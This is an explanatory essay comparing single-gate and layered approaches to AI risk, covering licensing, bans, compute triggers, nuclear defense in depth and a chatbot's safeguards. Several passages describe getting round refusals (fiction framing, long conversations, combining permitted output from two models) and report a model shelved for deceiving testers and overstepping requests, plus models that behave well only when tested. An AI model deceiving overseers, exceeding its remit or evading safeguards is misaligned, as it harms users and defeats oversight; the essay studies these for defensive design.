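# Designing AI risk interventions that fail gracefully

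## What graceful and catastrophic failure mean

An AI risk intervention is any rule, institution or technical measure that people adopt to reduce the risk from artificial intelligence, such as a licensing law or a filter on a chatbot's answers. Any intervention can fail. A graceful failure does limited damage, is noticed early and can be repaired, and it leaves some protection in place. A catastrophic failure removes all the protection at once, sometimes before anyone has noticed. The distinction comes from engineering and computer security, and writers on AI policy have begun to apply it to laws and regulators as well as to machines.

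### A license and a refusal layer

Suppose a country requires companies to get a license from a national regulator before they release a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time). The regulator is then a gatekeeper, the one body whose approval a developer needs to train or release a model. Its examiners test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and refuse a license to any model that has them.

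Now suppose the test has a gap, so the examiners license a model that has the ability they were testing for, and the developer releases it. Hospitals, software firms and other agencies take the license as proof that someone has checked the model, so few check for themselves, and the first sign of trouble may be the harm itself. The developer can switch the model off if it runs only on the developer's own computers. But nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter them.

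The regulator can also simply stop working. A court might suspend the licensing law, or the examiners might resign and nobody replace them. Depending on how legislators wrote the law, this either lets developers release any model or blocks all new ones, including those that defenders want for finding software flaws.

This regulator is stricter than anything the United States has formally adopted. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) and the Center for American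 Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nonetheless describe the result as licensing in practice. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), state laws in California, New York and Illinois instead center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

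The other example is a chatbot whose only protection is its refusal layer, the habit of declining dangerous requests. The developer creates this habit by rewarding such refusals during training, but the model usually still has the dangerous knowledge afterwards. A user who finds wording that doesn't trigger the habit, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction, gets an answer that draws on everything the model can do. No filter checks the answer before the user sees it, and no monitor flags the conversation. Developers usually add other safeguards to a deployed model, but this example leaves them out to keep the problem simple.

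In each example, the failure of one component is enough to remove all the protection. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure. The term also covers offices and people. An agency in which only one examiner understands the biology tests has a single point of failure, however large its budget.

### Four properties of graceful failure

Charles Mann's *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), a magazine profile of the cryptographer and security consultant Bruce Schneier, brought much of this vocabulary to a general audience. Schneier had promoted strong encryption for years but had come to think he had expected too much of it. Even unbreakable encryption gives no protection once someone records the password as its owner types it. He concluded that the most important thing about a security measure is how well it fails. Good measures are what engineers call "ductile", meaning they give way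 gradually under load, while brittle ones hold perfectly until they snap. Several cases in the article help to distinguish four properties that the word "graceful" covers.

One difference between graceful and catastrophic failure is how much protection remains. Schneier preferred reinforced cockpit doors to ever more elaborate passenger screening because a hijacker who gets a weapon past the screeners still cannot reach the controls. The chatbot has no comparable barrier behind its refusal layer.

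How soon someone notices a failure matters as much, because damage accumulates while people keep trusting a safeguard that no longer works. In 2002 the media company Vivendi Universal announced that hackers had broken into its electronic system for shareholder votes. The system had replaced paper ballots, so nobody could recount the votes or independently confirm that the attack had happened.

Failures also differ in how far the damage spreads. While Mann was checking in at Seattle's airport, a concession worker ran through a metal detector and disappeared onto the underground train between terminals. The authorities soon identified the worker, but they still had to empty every terminal and screen everyone again, including passengers already on board, and flights across the country ran late. Schneier suggested putting a button beside the x-ray machines to stop the train, which would confine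 a breach to one terminal. Damage is hard to contain in software because every copy of a chatbot has the same parameters, so a phrase that defeats one copy will generally defeat them all.

The last property is how easily people can repair the failure. A bank can replace a stolen credit card number. Schneier's counterexample was a national identity card that relies on fingerprints, because someone whose fingerprint is stolen cannot get a new one.

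A failure can rate well on some of these properties and badly on others. For example, if an open-weight release goes wrong, the failure may be in the news the same day and still be impossible to fix. Designers can also work on each property separately, as possible additions to the two examples show.

| Property | Addition to the licensing system | Addition to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Protection that remains | Developers stay liable for harm even from licensed models | A separate filter checks answers before users see them |
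| Time until someone notices | Examiners retest models after release and collect incident reports | A monitor flags suspicious conversations for staff |
| Spread of the damage | A first license covers only a small group of users | Only users with verified identities can ask about certain subjects |
| Ease of repair | The regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and can retrain it |

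### Open, closed and other terms

A control fails closed if it blocks everything when it breaks, and fails open if it lets everything through. Train air brakes fail closed because air pressure holds them off, so when a hose splits and the pressure drops, the brakes come on and the train stops. The magnetic lock on an office fire exit fails open because it needs current to hold the door shut, so the door is released when the power goes out.

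Neither is safe in general. A fire exit that lets people out of a burning building can also let thieves in. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *fail safe* in its glossary as preventing damage to life, property and data when something breaks, but adds that the failure "still might cause a security compromise".

Legislators make the same choice when they write a deadline into a licensing law. Suppose the regulator has 90 days to answer an application. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed regulator blocks every release it doesn't get to, including harmless ones. If silence counts as approval, those releases go ahead without review. A refusal layer can fail in both directions, letting through a disguised request for a nerve agent recipe while blocking a nurse's question about what dose of a painkiller is lethal.

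Defense in depth addresses a single point of failure by using several safeguards, so that protection remains when one fails. A common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness disables several safeguards at once, can defeat this arrangement. For example, two smoke alarms are better than one, unless both run on the same circuit and the fire burns through the wire. Similarly, if a developer builds a chatbot's filter from the same model as the chatbot, one cleverly worded prompt may get past both. How much protection an extra safeguard adds depends heavily on how often common-cause failures happen.

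Safeguards of this kind aim to prevent harm. Resilience is the capacity of a system or a society to absorb harm, respond and recover. Spare hospital beds add to it, as does a software firm's ability to patch a flaw within a day. Policy writers often contrast it with nonproliferation, which reduces risk by restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' safety policies focus heavily on prevention. They contain tests and deployment gates, but little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would coordinate if those measures failed.

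Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and completely people can undo an intervention or its effects. Undoing the intervention may not undo its effects. A legislature can repeal a licensing law in an afternoon, but most of the small developers who went out of business under it will not come back. Reversible measures preserve option value, the value of being able to choose later, when people know more.

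Capture happens when a regulator or auditor comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public interest. It doesn't require bribery. Examiners may hope for jobs with the developers, or depend on them for technical knowledge, and gradually come to share their view of what counts as dangerous. Capture is hard to notice early because a captured regulator still processes applications and issues licenses, so from outside it can look just like a working one.

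### From engineering to institutions

Engineers usually call this ideal graceful degradation. O'Reilly's *Thesis 73*, an excerpt from a book on computers built into everyday surroundings, defines it as losing functions progressively instead of all at once. The computing-dictionary entry *fail-soft* defines it more narrowly, as continuing to provide a reduced level of service despite a single fault. The standard example is an airliner that loses one of its two engines and lands on the other.

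Political thinkers had reached a similar idea in a different way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought political theory should start by asking how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He made this argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He valued elections mainly as a regular, nonviolent way to remove such rulers, and he wanted other powers to balance theirs while they held office. James Madison had called such safeguards "auxiliary precautions". Popper also favored reforming one institution at a time, because people can see what a small change did and correct it, whereas a sweeping reform alters so much at once that nobody can tell which part caused which effect.

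Recent work on AI policy draws on both traditions. Asterisk's essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* (May 2026) starts with airplanes and then turns to the US government, raising the concern that AI rules work only while a cooperative executive branch administers them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) defines institutional resilience, one of its six conditions for legitimate authority over AI systems, as graceful degradation under stress.

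The analogy between aircraft and institutions has limits. An engine failure sets off an alarm in the cockpit, but an institution's failure may go unnoticed. Attackers also study safeguards for weaknesses, companies lobby, and officials consider their own careers. An institution can therefore fail in a way that somebody chose, which is rarely true of an engine.

### Three ways to fail

A failure mode is a specific way an intervention can stop working or do harm. Failure modes fall into three groups, and Schneier had names for two of them.

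The intervention may not prevent the harm. Schneier called this simple failure. Mann illustrated it with face recognition at Boston's airport, which about 25 million passengers used in 2001. If the software wrongly flagged 0.68 percent of them, it would pick out some 170,000 innocent people a year, or almost 500 a day, and the guards would soon stop paying attention to its alerts. Licensing would fail in the same way if examiners approved a dangerous model.

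An intervention can also leave people worse off than they were without it, which Schneier called subtractive failure. In the 1990s, carmakers made ignitions very hard to hot-wire. This made thefts from parking lots less likely, but apparently contributed to a rise in carjacking, which is more dangerous for the driver. A licensing regime would fail this way if it delayed a model that hospitals or network defenders needed, or if the license led everyone else to be less careful.

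Finally, someone may turn the intervention to another purpose. A government with the power to withhold licenses for safety reasons could withhold them from a company that had criticized it. The James Madison Institute, a think tank opposed to such a regime, argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power for a later administration, however good the intentions behind it. The mechanism is plausible, though "inevitably" may be too strong. It differs from capture in that the pressure comes from the government instead of the industry. The licensing system can be misused in this way even while it works as designed.

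### Where the main views part

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what to build. Supporters of one strong control want a single gate, such as the license, because one body can then hold the expertise and the responsibility, and because even one dangerous release could do unacceptable harm. Supporters of layered defense expect every safeguard to have gaps, so they want several with gaps in different places. Supporters of resilience and dispersed authority expect some dangers to get past any gate and some gatekeepers to go wrong, so they want to strengthen society's ability to cope and to divide power over AI among many bodies.

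Five questions divide them:

- Do the layers fail together? If one trick or one budget cut can disable several safeguards, a long list of layers may protect little better than a single good one.
- How often do safeguards cause harm of their own? The more they do, the weaker the case for adding another just to be careful.
- Can companies capture the gatekeeper, or a government misuse it? A strong gate is worth most in honest hands and does most damage in the wrong ones.
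- Can people undo a mistaken intervention? If they can, there is less to lose by acting early on thin evidence.
- Is there time to recover when a safeguard fails? A society can learn from a wave of AI-assisted fraud and do better the following year, but a harm that arrives within hours, or kills most of the people who would respond to it, leaves resilience very little to work with.

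## The case for one strong control

The argument for one strong control concerns intelligent adversaries, which, unlike floods, look for weaknesses in a defense. Oscar Delaney (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that such an adversary can probe each layer and aim at its weakest point, so a capable enough attacker gets past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. In Delaney's example, adding more consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs will not stop a state hacking team that knows of software flaws nobody else has found, so one highly secure barrier is a better use of the money. Delaney expects that in AI the adversary will often be a formidable state or a superhuman AI.

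Suppose, for example, that a chatbot has five filters, and each independently stops half of all amateur attempts to misuse it. Only one attempt in 32 gets past all five. But suppose a skilled attacker beats each filter 99 times in 100. The five together stop about 5 percent of that attacker's attempts, and a sixth would add roughly one percentage point. A single barrier that stopped 90 percent of the same attacker's attempts would work far better, and its advantage would be even larger if the filters tended to fail together.

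In a reply to the post, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children standing in a line in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not see a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. They add a second barrier because even a good one sometimes fails, not as an excuse to build bad ones. Delaney answered that resources are limited, so designers still have to choose between a few stronger layers and more weaker ones. Both can be right, because an extra layer is worth having if it takes few resources, while Delaney's argument applies when diverting resources to it would weaken the main barrier. Covid policy may be an example. Delaney suggests that masks, distancing and contact tracing were perhaps less cost-effective than putting more resources into testing and approving vaccines faster.

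A single barrier is also easier to check. Each added component interacts with the others, which makes mistakes more likely and gives attackers more to exploit. An examiner can take a claim such as "the model cannot reveal this recipe, because nothing in its training data contained it" and look for a flawed step. It is much harder to verify that eight imperfect filters keep the combined risk below some figure. Delaney would far rather have one strong argument with checkable steps for a superintelligent system's safety than many vaguer ones, but concedes that such arguments are hard to find and may contain an unnoticed flaw.

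A single control also makes responsibility clearer. If a dangerous request gets past a developer's filter, a cloud provider's monitoring and a customer's checks, each company can say it was relying on the others. When only one agency gives approval, the public knows who made the decision, though lobbyists also know whom to pressure. Drug regulation also makes it clear which company is responsible. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a drug's sponsor, the firm that prepares and submits the application, whether or not that firm discovered the molecule.

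The last reason for using one strong control is that some harms can't be undone, so the control has to work the first time. Carpenter and Ezell generally favor learning from lighter regulation first, but they acknowledge that the most severe risks, once they materialize, may create conditions that are hard to escape.

### How approval would work

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. A duty to report results is not enough on its own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not make release depend on them.

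Licensing had many supporters that year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that he wanted an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI deployments. Microsoft, the Future of Life Institute and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley all proposed plans that involved licenses. Such plans differed on whether a company would need permission to develop a model, to deploy one or to run a large data center. Libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea.

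Carpenter and Ezell think the debate relied too much on vague comparisons with the FDA, so they set out what the agency actually does. Applied to a frontier model, the same sequence would look roughly like this:

1. The developer registers the model before testing begins, as a drug company registers a molecule before giving it to people.
2. The developer runs the tests that the regulator requires. These would include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. The regulator sees the results at about the same time as the developer.
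3. The developer submits a dossier containing the results and supporting documents.
4. The regulator decides, on the basis of the dossier, whether the developer may release the model.
5. After release, the regulator collects incident reports, can order further tests and can withdraw the approval.

Much of the benefit comes before the regulator makes a decision, because a firm that expects the regulator to be stricter than its own managers has a reason to test more thoroughly. Those tests also account for most of the system's cost. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. AI developers, which replace their models every few months, would presumably face the same pressure.

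Frontier AI fits this system badly. A molecule stays the same after approval, whereas users can change what a model can do by retraining it or connecting it to other software. Drug examiners also know which injuries to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for instance, and can estimate its probability from a trial. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and red-teamers tend to test for dangers they have already imagined. Financial stress tests had the same weakness before the 2008 crisis, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

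Enforcement requires staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no similar workforce exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get firms to finish the studies they promise at approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but could develop. American drug law developed slowly. The 1906 act let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Supporters of a strong approval gate can reply that 56 years is too long to wait when the worst outcome is permanent.

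### A ban on superintelligence

An international ban is a stricter control of the same kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that if anyone used current methods to build a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly everything), it would kill everyone. Under their plan, governments would stop the development of more capable AI and the publication of research that advances it.

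The forum post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* describes three dangers of a ban. It might fail to stop superintelligence and instead hand the lead to a secret laboratory. Companies that saw a ban coming might race to finish first. And because safety research overlaps with research that makes models more capable, a ban on publication might slow the work that would make a superintelligence safe. These dangers matter most to people who put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has less to lose from a plan that backfires.

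A commenter who defended the plan argued that a moratorium should make secret projects rarer, since they are easier to start today, when almost no controls exist, though a badly designed one might make any that survive more likely to succeed. The commenter also argued that the threat of a ban would mostly make reckless behavior happen earlier, while the systems are weaker, and that safety researchers could continue their work under classification, as nuclear scientists do at Los Alamos.

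Much of this disagreement depends on how much computing power a superintelligence would need. If it needs enormous data centers, inspectors can find them. If a small group could build one cheaply, a ban would stop law-abiding developers and leave the work to people willing to break the rules. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, addresses a different version of the changed-winner problem, the fear that China would overtake a slower United States. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and so has room to slow down, though that lead would help less against a laboratory nobody knows about.

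Governments might not sign a ban at all. Writing when Washington had little interest in any AI treaty, Anton Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that neither great power would let inspectors near its most valuable secrets. Negotiations also take years, during which governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and why it matters. Leicht therefore recommends preparing narrow agreements that leaders can adopt quickly in a crisis. This may be realistic about diplomacy, but waiting for a crisis gives up the main advantage of a ban, which is that it comes before the first catastrophe.

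### The trigger as a single point of failure

Any license or ban needs a rule, or trigger, for deciding which models it covers. The trigger is a single point of failure because examiners never see a model that falls outside it, however good their tests are.

Legislators have usually chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, used the same compute figure together with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Neither law requires a license, but a licensing law could easily use the same compute threshold.

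A threshold of 10^26 training operations would miss a good deal if it were the only control. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models. He said that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic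 more than most of its competitors.

The disclosure also matters for a ban, because inspectors would probably look for large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous work, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Guessing as an outsider, Nesov estimated that matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the efficiency gains of 2026. If that is right, the threshold still covers the strongest models for now, but further gains in efficiency will keep pushing capable models below it.

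Another possible trigger is based on what training achieves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems,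 so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose attaching the rules to companies instead of models. They had seen compute triggers fail well before Kaplan's disclosure. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that used the 10^26 line. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. That reasoning uses computing power each time someone uses the model, and a threshold on training compute does not count it. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

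Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation that produced synthetic training data, or a training run that crashed and had to restart. A large model might also discover a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a small but powerful model. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation would be worse in one respect, since developers could avoid it by not looking for them.

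Their sample statute instead covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic would almost certainly qualify. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though some of that presumably went to serving customers rather than research and development.

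Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer changes its models constantly, and it can cause harm without releasing anything, for example by letting a foreign government steal a training method. Under their approach, a developer might report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, and report major decisions in between, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model.

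Under a strict form of control, regulators would treat AI laboratories like nuclear plants, which need operating licenses and undergo continuous inspection. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a limit that also applies to the whole company. Independent auditors would verify how each developer divides its computing power, and a cap would restrict the share used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think that delay is probably too short unless a more durable regime follows.

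Developers could try to evade a spending trigger by splitting themselves into subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. Cheap models are a more serious problem. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a spending trigger will miss many of the people who build them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Their proposal moves the single point of failure from the model's training to the developer's budget. It is probably safer there, since a company's spending is easier to audit and less likely to change with each new technique, but falling training costs would still weaken the trigger.

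### A gate that held

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. The decision had a commercial cost. Observers expected the model to be a major improvement on one that OpenAI had launched earlier in September, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

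This is good evidence that tests before release can stop a valuable product. But OpenAI set the standard itself and could have chosen a lower one. The model also misbehaved where testers could see it. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of a model that behaves well only during tests, and such a model might have passed.

Canceling a release doesn't get rid of the model either. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use it, whereas thieves can copy a model's parameters. Staff may also keep using an unreleased model inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe for internal use as well as for customers, but a control applied at release protects only customers.

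## The case for many layers of defense

OpenAI could stop GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved during testing. Supporters of layered defense plan for models that misbehave only after release, and they judge a safety system by the protection that remains when one part fails. The idea, also called defense in depth, began in military strategy, according to the EA Forum's entry on the term. Nuclear engineers later developed it in detail, and some AI developers now use the term for the safeguards around their models.

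### Five levels in a nuclear plant

A water-cooled reactor typically has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the outside world: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment structure. Barriers alone are not enough, because an accident can damage one after another. Engineers therefore added levels of protection to keep the barriers intact. INSAG's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five:

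1. Prevention. A suitable site, generous design margins, sound materials and trained operators keep the plant running normally.
2. Control of abnormal operation. Instruments detect a drift in temperature or pressure, and automatic systems bring the plant back to normal.
3. Control of the accidents that designers planned for. If a coolant pipe breaks, for example, emergency systems protect the core.
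4. Management of severe accidents. Operators use whatever still works, including any available source of fresh water, to protect the containment and limit the release of radioactive material.
5. Emergency response outside the plant. The authorities measure radiation, shelter or evacuate people and control the food supply.

Each level exists in case the previous one fails. INSAG gives prevention priority because a plant becomes less predictable as it moves away from normal operation. But it insists on evacuation plans even where everyone expects the first four levels to hold. It also does not let designers use accident management as an excuse for flaws in earlier levels, and a plant may not keep running without one element of its defenses merely because the others remain. By that last rule, an AI developer whose monitoring system broke down would have to stop serving the model, even if its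 filters still worked.

All this depends on the levels being independent. A fire could cause an accident and also destroy the equipment for dealing with it, so plants keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. Separation doesn't help if every duplicate has the same design error, so INSAG also recommends diversity, meaning equipment that does the same job in a different way. Designers can't provide independent levels of defense against some failures, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel, so they rely on extra safety margins, careful choice of materials and regular inspection.

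Several independent barriers can also be easier to check than a single one. Suppose a regulator will accept one failure in a million emergencies. A single barrier would have to be that reliable, and nobody could test it often enough to confirm that it was. Three independent barriers would each need to stop only 99 emergencies in 100, which a few thousand tests could confirm. INSAG makes the same point about reactors. With several independent levels, each can be moderately reliable, so engineers can observe its failures and learn how often it fails. When levels are few or overlap, each must fail less often, which leaves engineers with less data. A single barrier is the better choice if someone can prove that it works, but with most current AI safeguards, people can only measure how well they work.

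INSAG restated the principle of defence in depth in 2024 for all types of nuclear installation, and the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known image of layered defense comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who in the 1990s compared an organization's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes, but a hazard that passes through one slice usually hits solid cheese in the next, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

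Reason described two ways holes appear. Active failures are errors and violations by the people doing the work, such as a nurse picking up the wrong syringe. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions, such as buying two drugs in nearly identical packages, and may do no harm for years. At an AI company, the latent condition might be a monitoring team too small to read all its alerts, and the active failure might be a tired reviewer's dismissal of an important one. The holes also open, close and move, so a system that passes an inspection may have holes that line up in every layer a few months later.

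This changes what investigators look for after an accident, since firing the nurse doesn't change the packages. But the model is only a picture, and it can't be used to work out how many holes a slice has or how often they will line up. It also fits accidents better than the deliberate attacks behind Delaney's objection to weak layers. Supporters can reply that searching for holes takes time and leaves traces. A layer that only slows an attacker down may still be useful if another layer monitors for attacks.

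### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the layers by the stage at which they stop a disaster. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery.

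Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as *p = c × g × e*, where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. If these are 10, 20 and 5 percent, the probability of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. Cutting *c* by five percentage points halves that figure, while cutting *g* by the same amount reduces it by only a quarter. They therefore advise planners to compare how many times each probability could be halved, rather than how many percentage points could be taken off it.

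This usually favors spending on all three layers. The first improvements to a layer tend to be cheap and later ones expensive, so at some point the next dollar does more good in another layer. Large asteroids are an exception. Once one has hit the Earth, hardly anything can keep the damage local, so *g* is close to 100 percent and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. A small budget may also run out before the first layer stops being the best buy. The three authors say that defense in depth tends to be optimal only when planners can spend a relatively large amount, which partly concedes Delaney's point about limited resources.

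The formula doesn't require the layers to be independent, because *g* and *e* are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out how work on one layer affects the others. They give the example of pandemic travel restrictions, which might slow research on a treatment.

Their most speculative example is an AI system that unexpectedly improves itself and then kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. All three layers would be weak against it, because nobody would have foreseen the danger, a single advance in the algorithm could take it to global scale, and a system hunting survivors might anticipate their plans. For a risk like this, the number of layers matters less than whether any of them would still work.

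### Layers inside the model

A chatbot's safeguards range from the data it learns from to the staff who respond to a breach. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a convenient example because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), anyone can use the latest version of Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, which gives them more freedom in biology and cybersecurity.

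The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. A developer can remove documents on topics such as making a pathogen more contagious, so the model never trains on them. This is the one layer that can still help after someone steals the model. It misses documents that the filter doesn't recognize, facts the model can infer from harmless sources, and anything a user pastes into the conversation. In each case it fails open, usually without anyone noticing, and the developer may have to retrain the model to fix the gap. An overly broad filter also removes useful medical information.

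Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on safety tests that the company published with the models in September, lists removing duplicates and classifying documents among the filtering methods. A good deal of dangerous knowledge remains after filtering. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The later layers have to keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it.

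Refusal training catches most plainly dangerous requests, and it adds almost no computation because it is part of the model. But it is brittle. Developers can train on only a sample of the ways people might phrase a request, and the model has to generalize to the rest. The same training also rewards the model for being helpful, so anything that makes a dangerous request look legitimate can lead it to comply. The model that processes a user's argument for an exception also determines whether to grant one, with no separate mechanism to enforce the rule.

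Anthropic's tests give some idea of how well this layer works alone. The company sent Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in seven languages, with its production classifiers and monitors turned off. With no added instructions, 94.67 percent of the responses were harmless, so about one in 19 gave some help. When it added the written safety instructions that accompany every conversation on its website, the harmless share rose to 99.53 percent, leaving about one failure in 210. The grading was strict. Many of the failed responses, for instance, discouraged drug use but included practical details. The instructions also slightly raised refusals of harmless requests, from zero to 0.34 percent.

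These were single requests, and most involved no elaborate deception. Anthropic's reviewers found that in longer conversations the model sometimes agreed to something it had earlier refused. When a researcher publicized a way around Fable 5's refusals in June, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was a well-known limitation of nearly all large language models and that the company's strongest protections operate separately from the model.

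### Classifiers, monitoring and access

Those protections are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation for dangerous content and block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early pair from Anthropic. The developers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate training examples. One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The input classifier also checks for attempts to get around the output classifier, so each covers some of the other's weak points.

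A classifier can check what someone asks for, but usually not who is asking or why. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers should block ransomware and allow debugging. Activities such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, fall in between. The classifiers block these too, because the work looks the same when a criminal does it. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material of little use. Anthropic calls this a safety margin.

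A classifier fails open when it misses a dangerous request and fails closed when it blocks a harmless one. The safety margin reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Most of Anthropic's interfaces also use what engineers call graceful degradation. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the interface sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of blocking it. A programmer whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets help, though of lower quality.

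Classifiers struggle most with harm that no single request reveals. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to attack software with known flaws. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions they built one by combining permitted material from Fable with a weaker model's work. Anthropic says the weaker model supplied the critical steps and that such models could probably get similar results unaided. If so, Fable's classifiers had little to catch.

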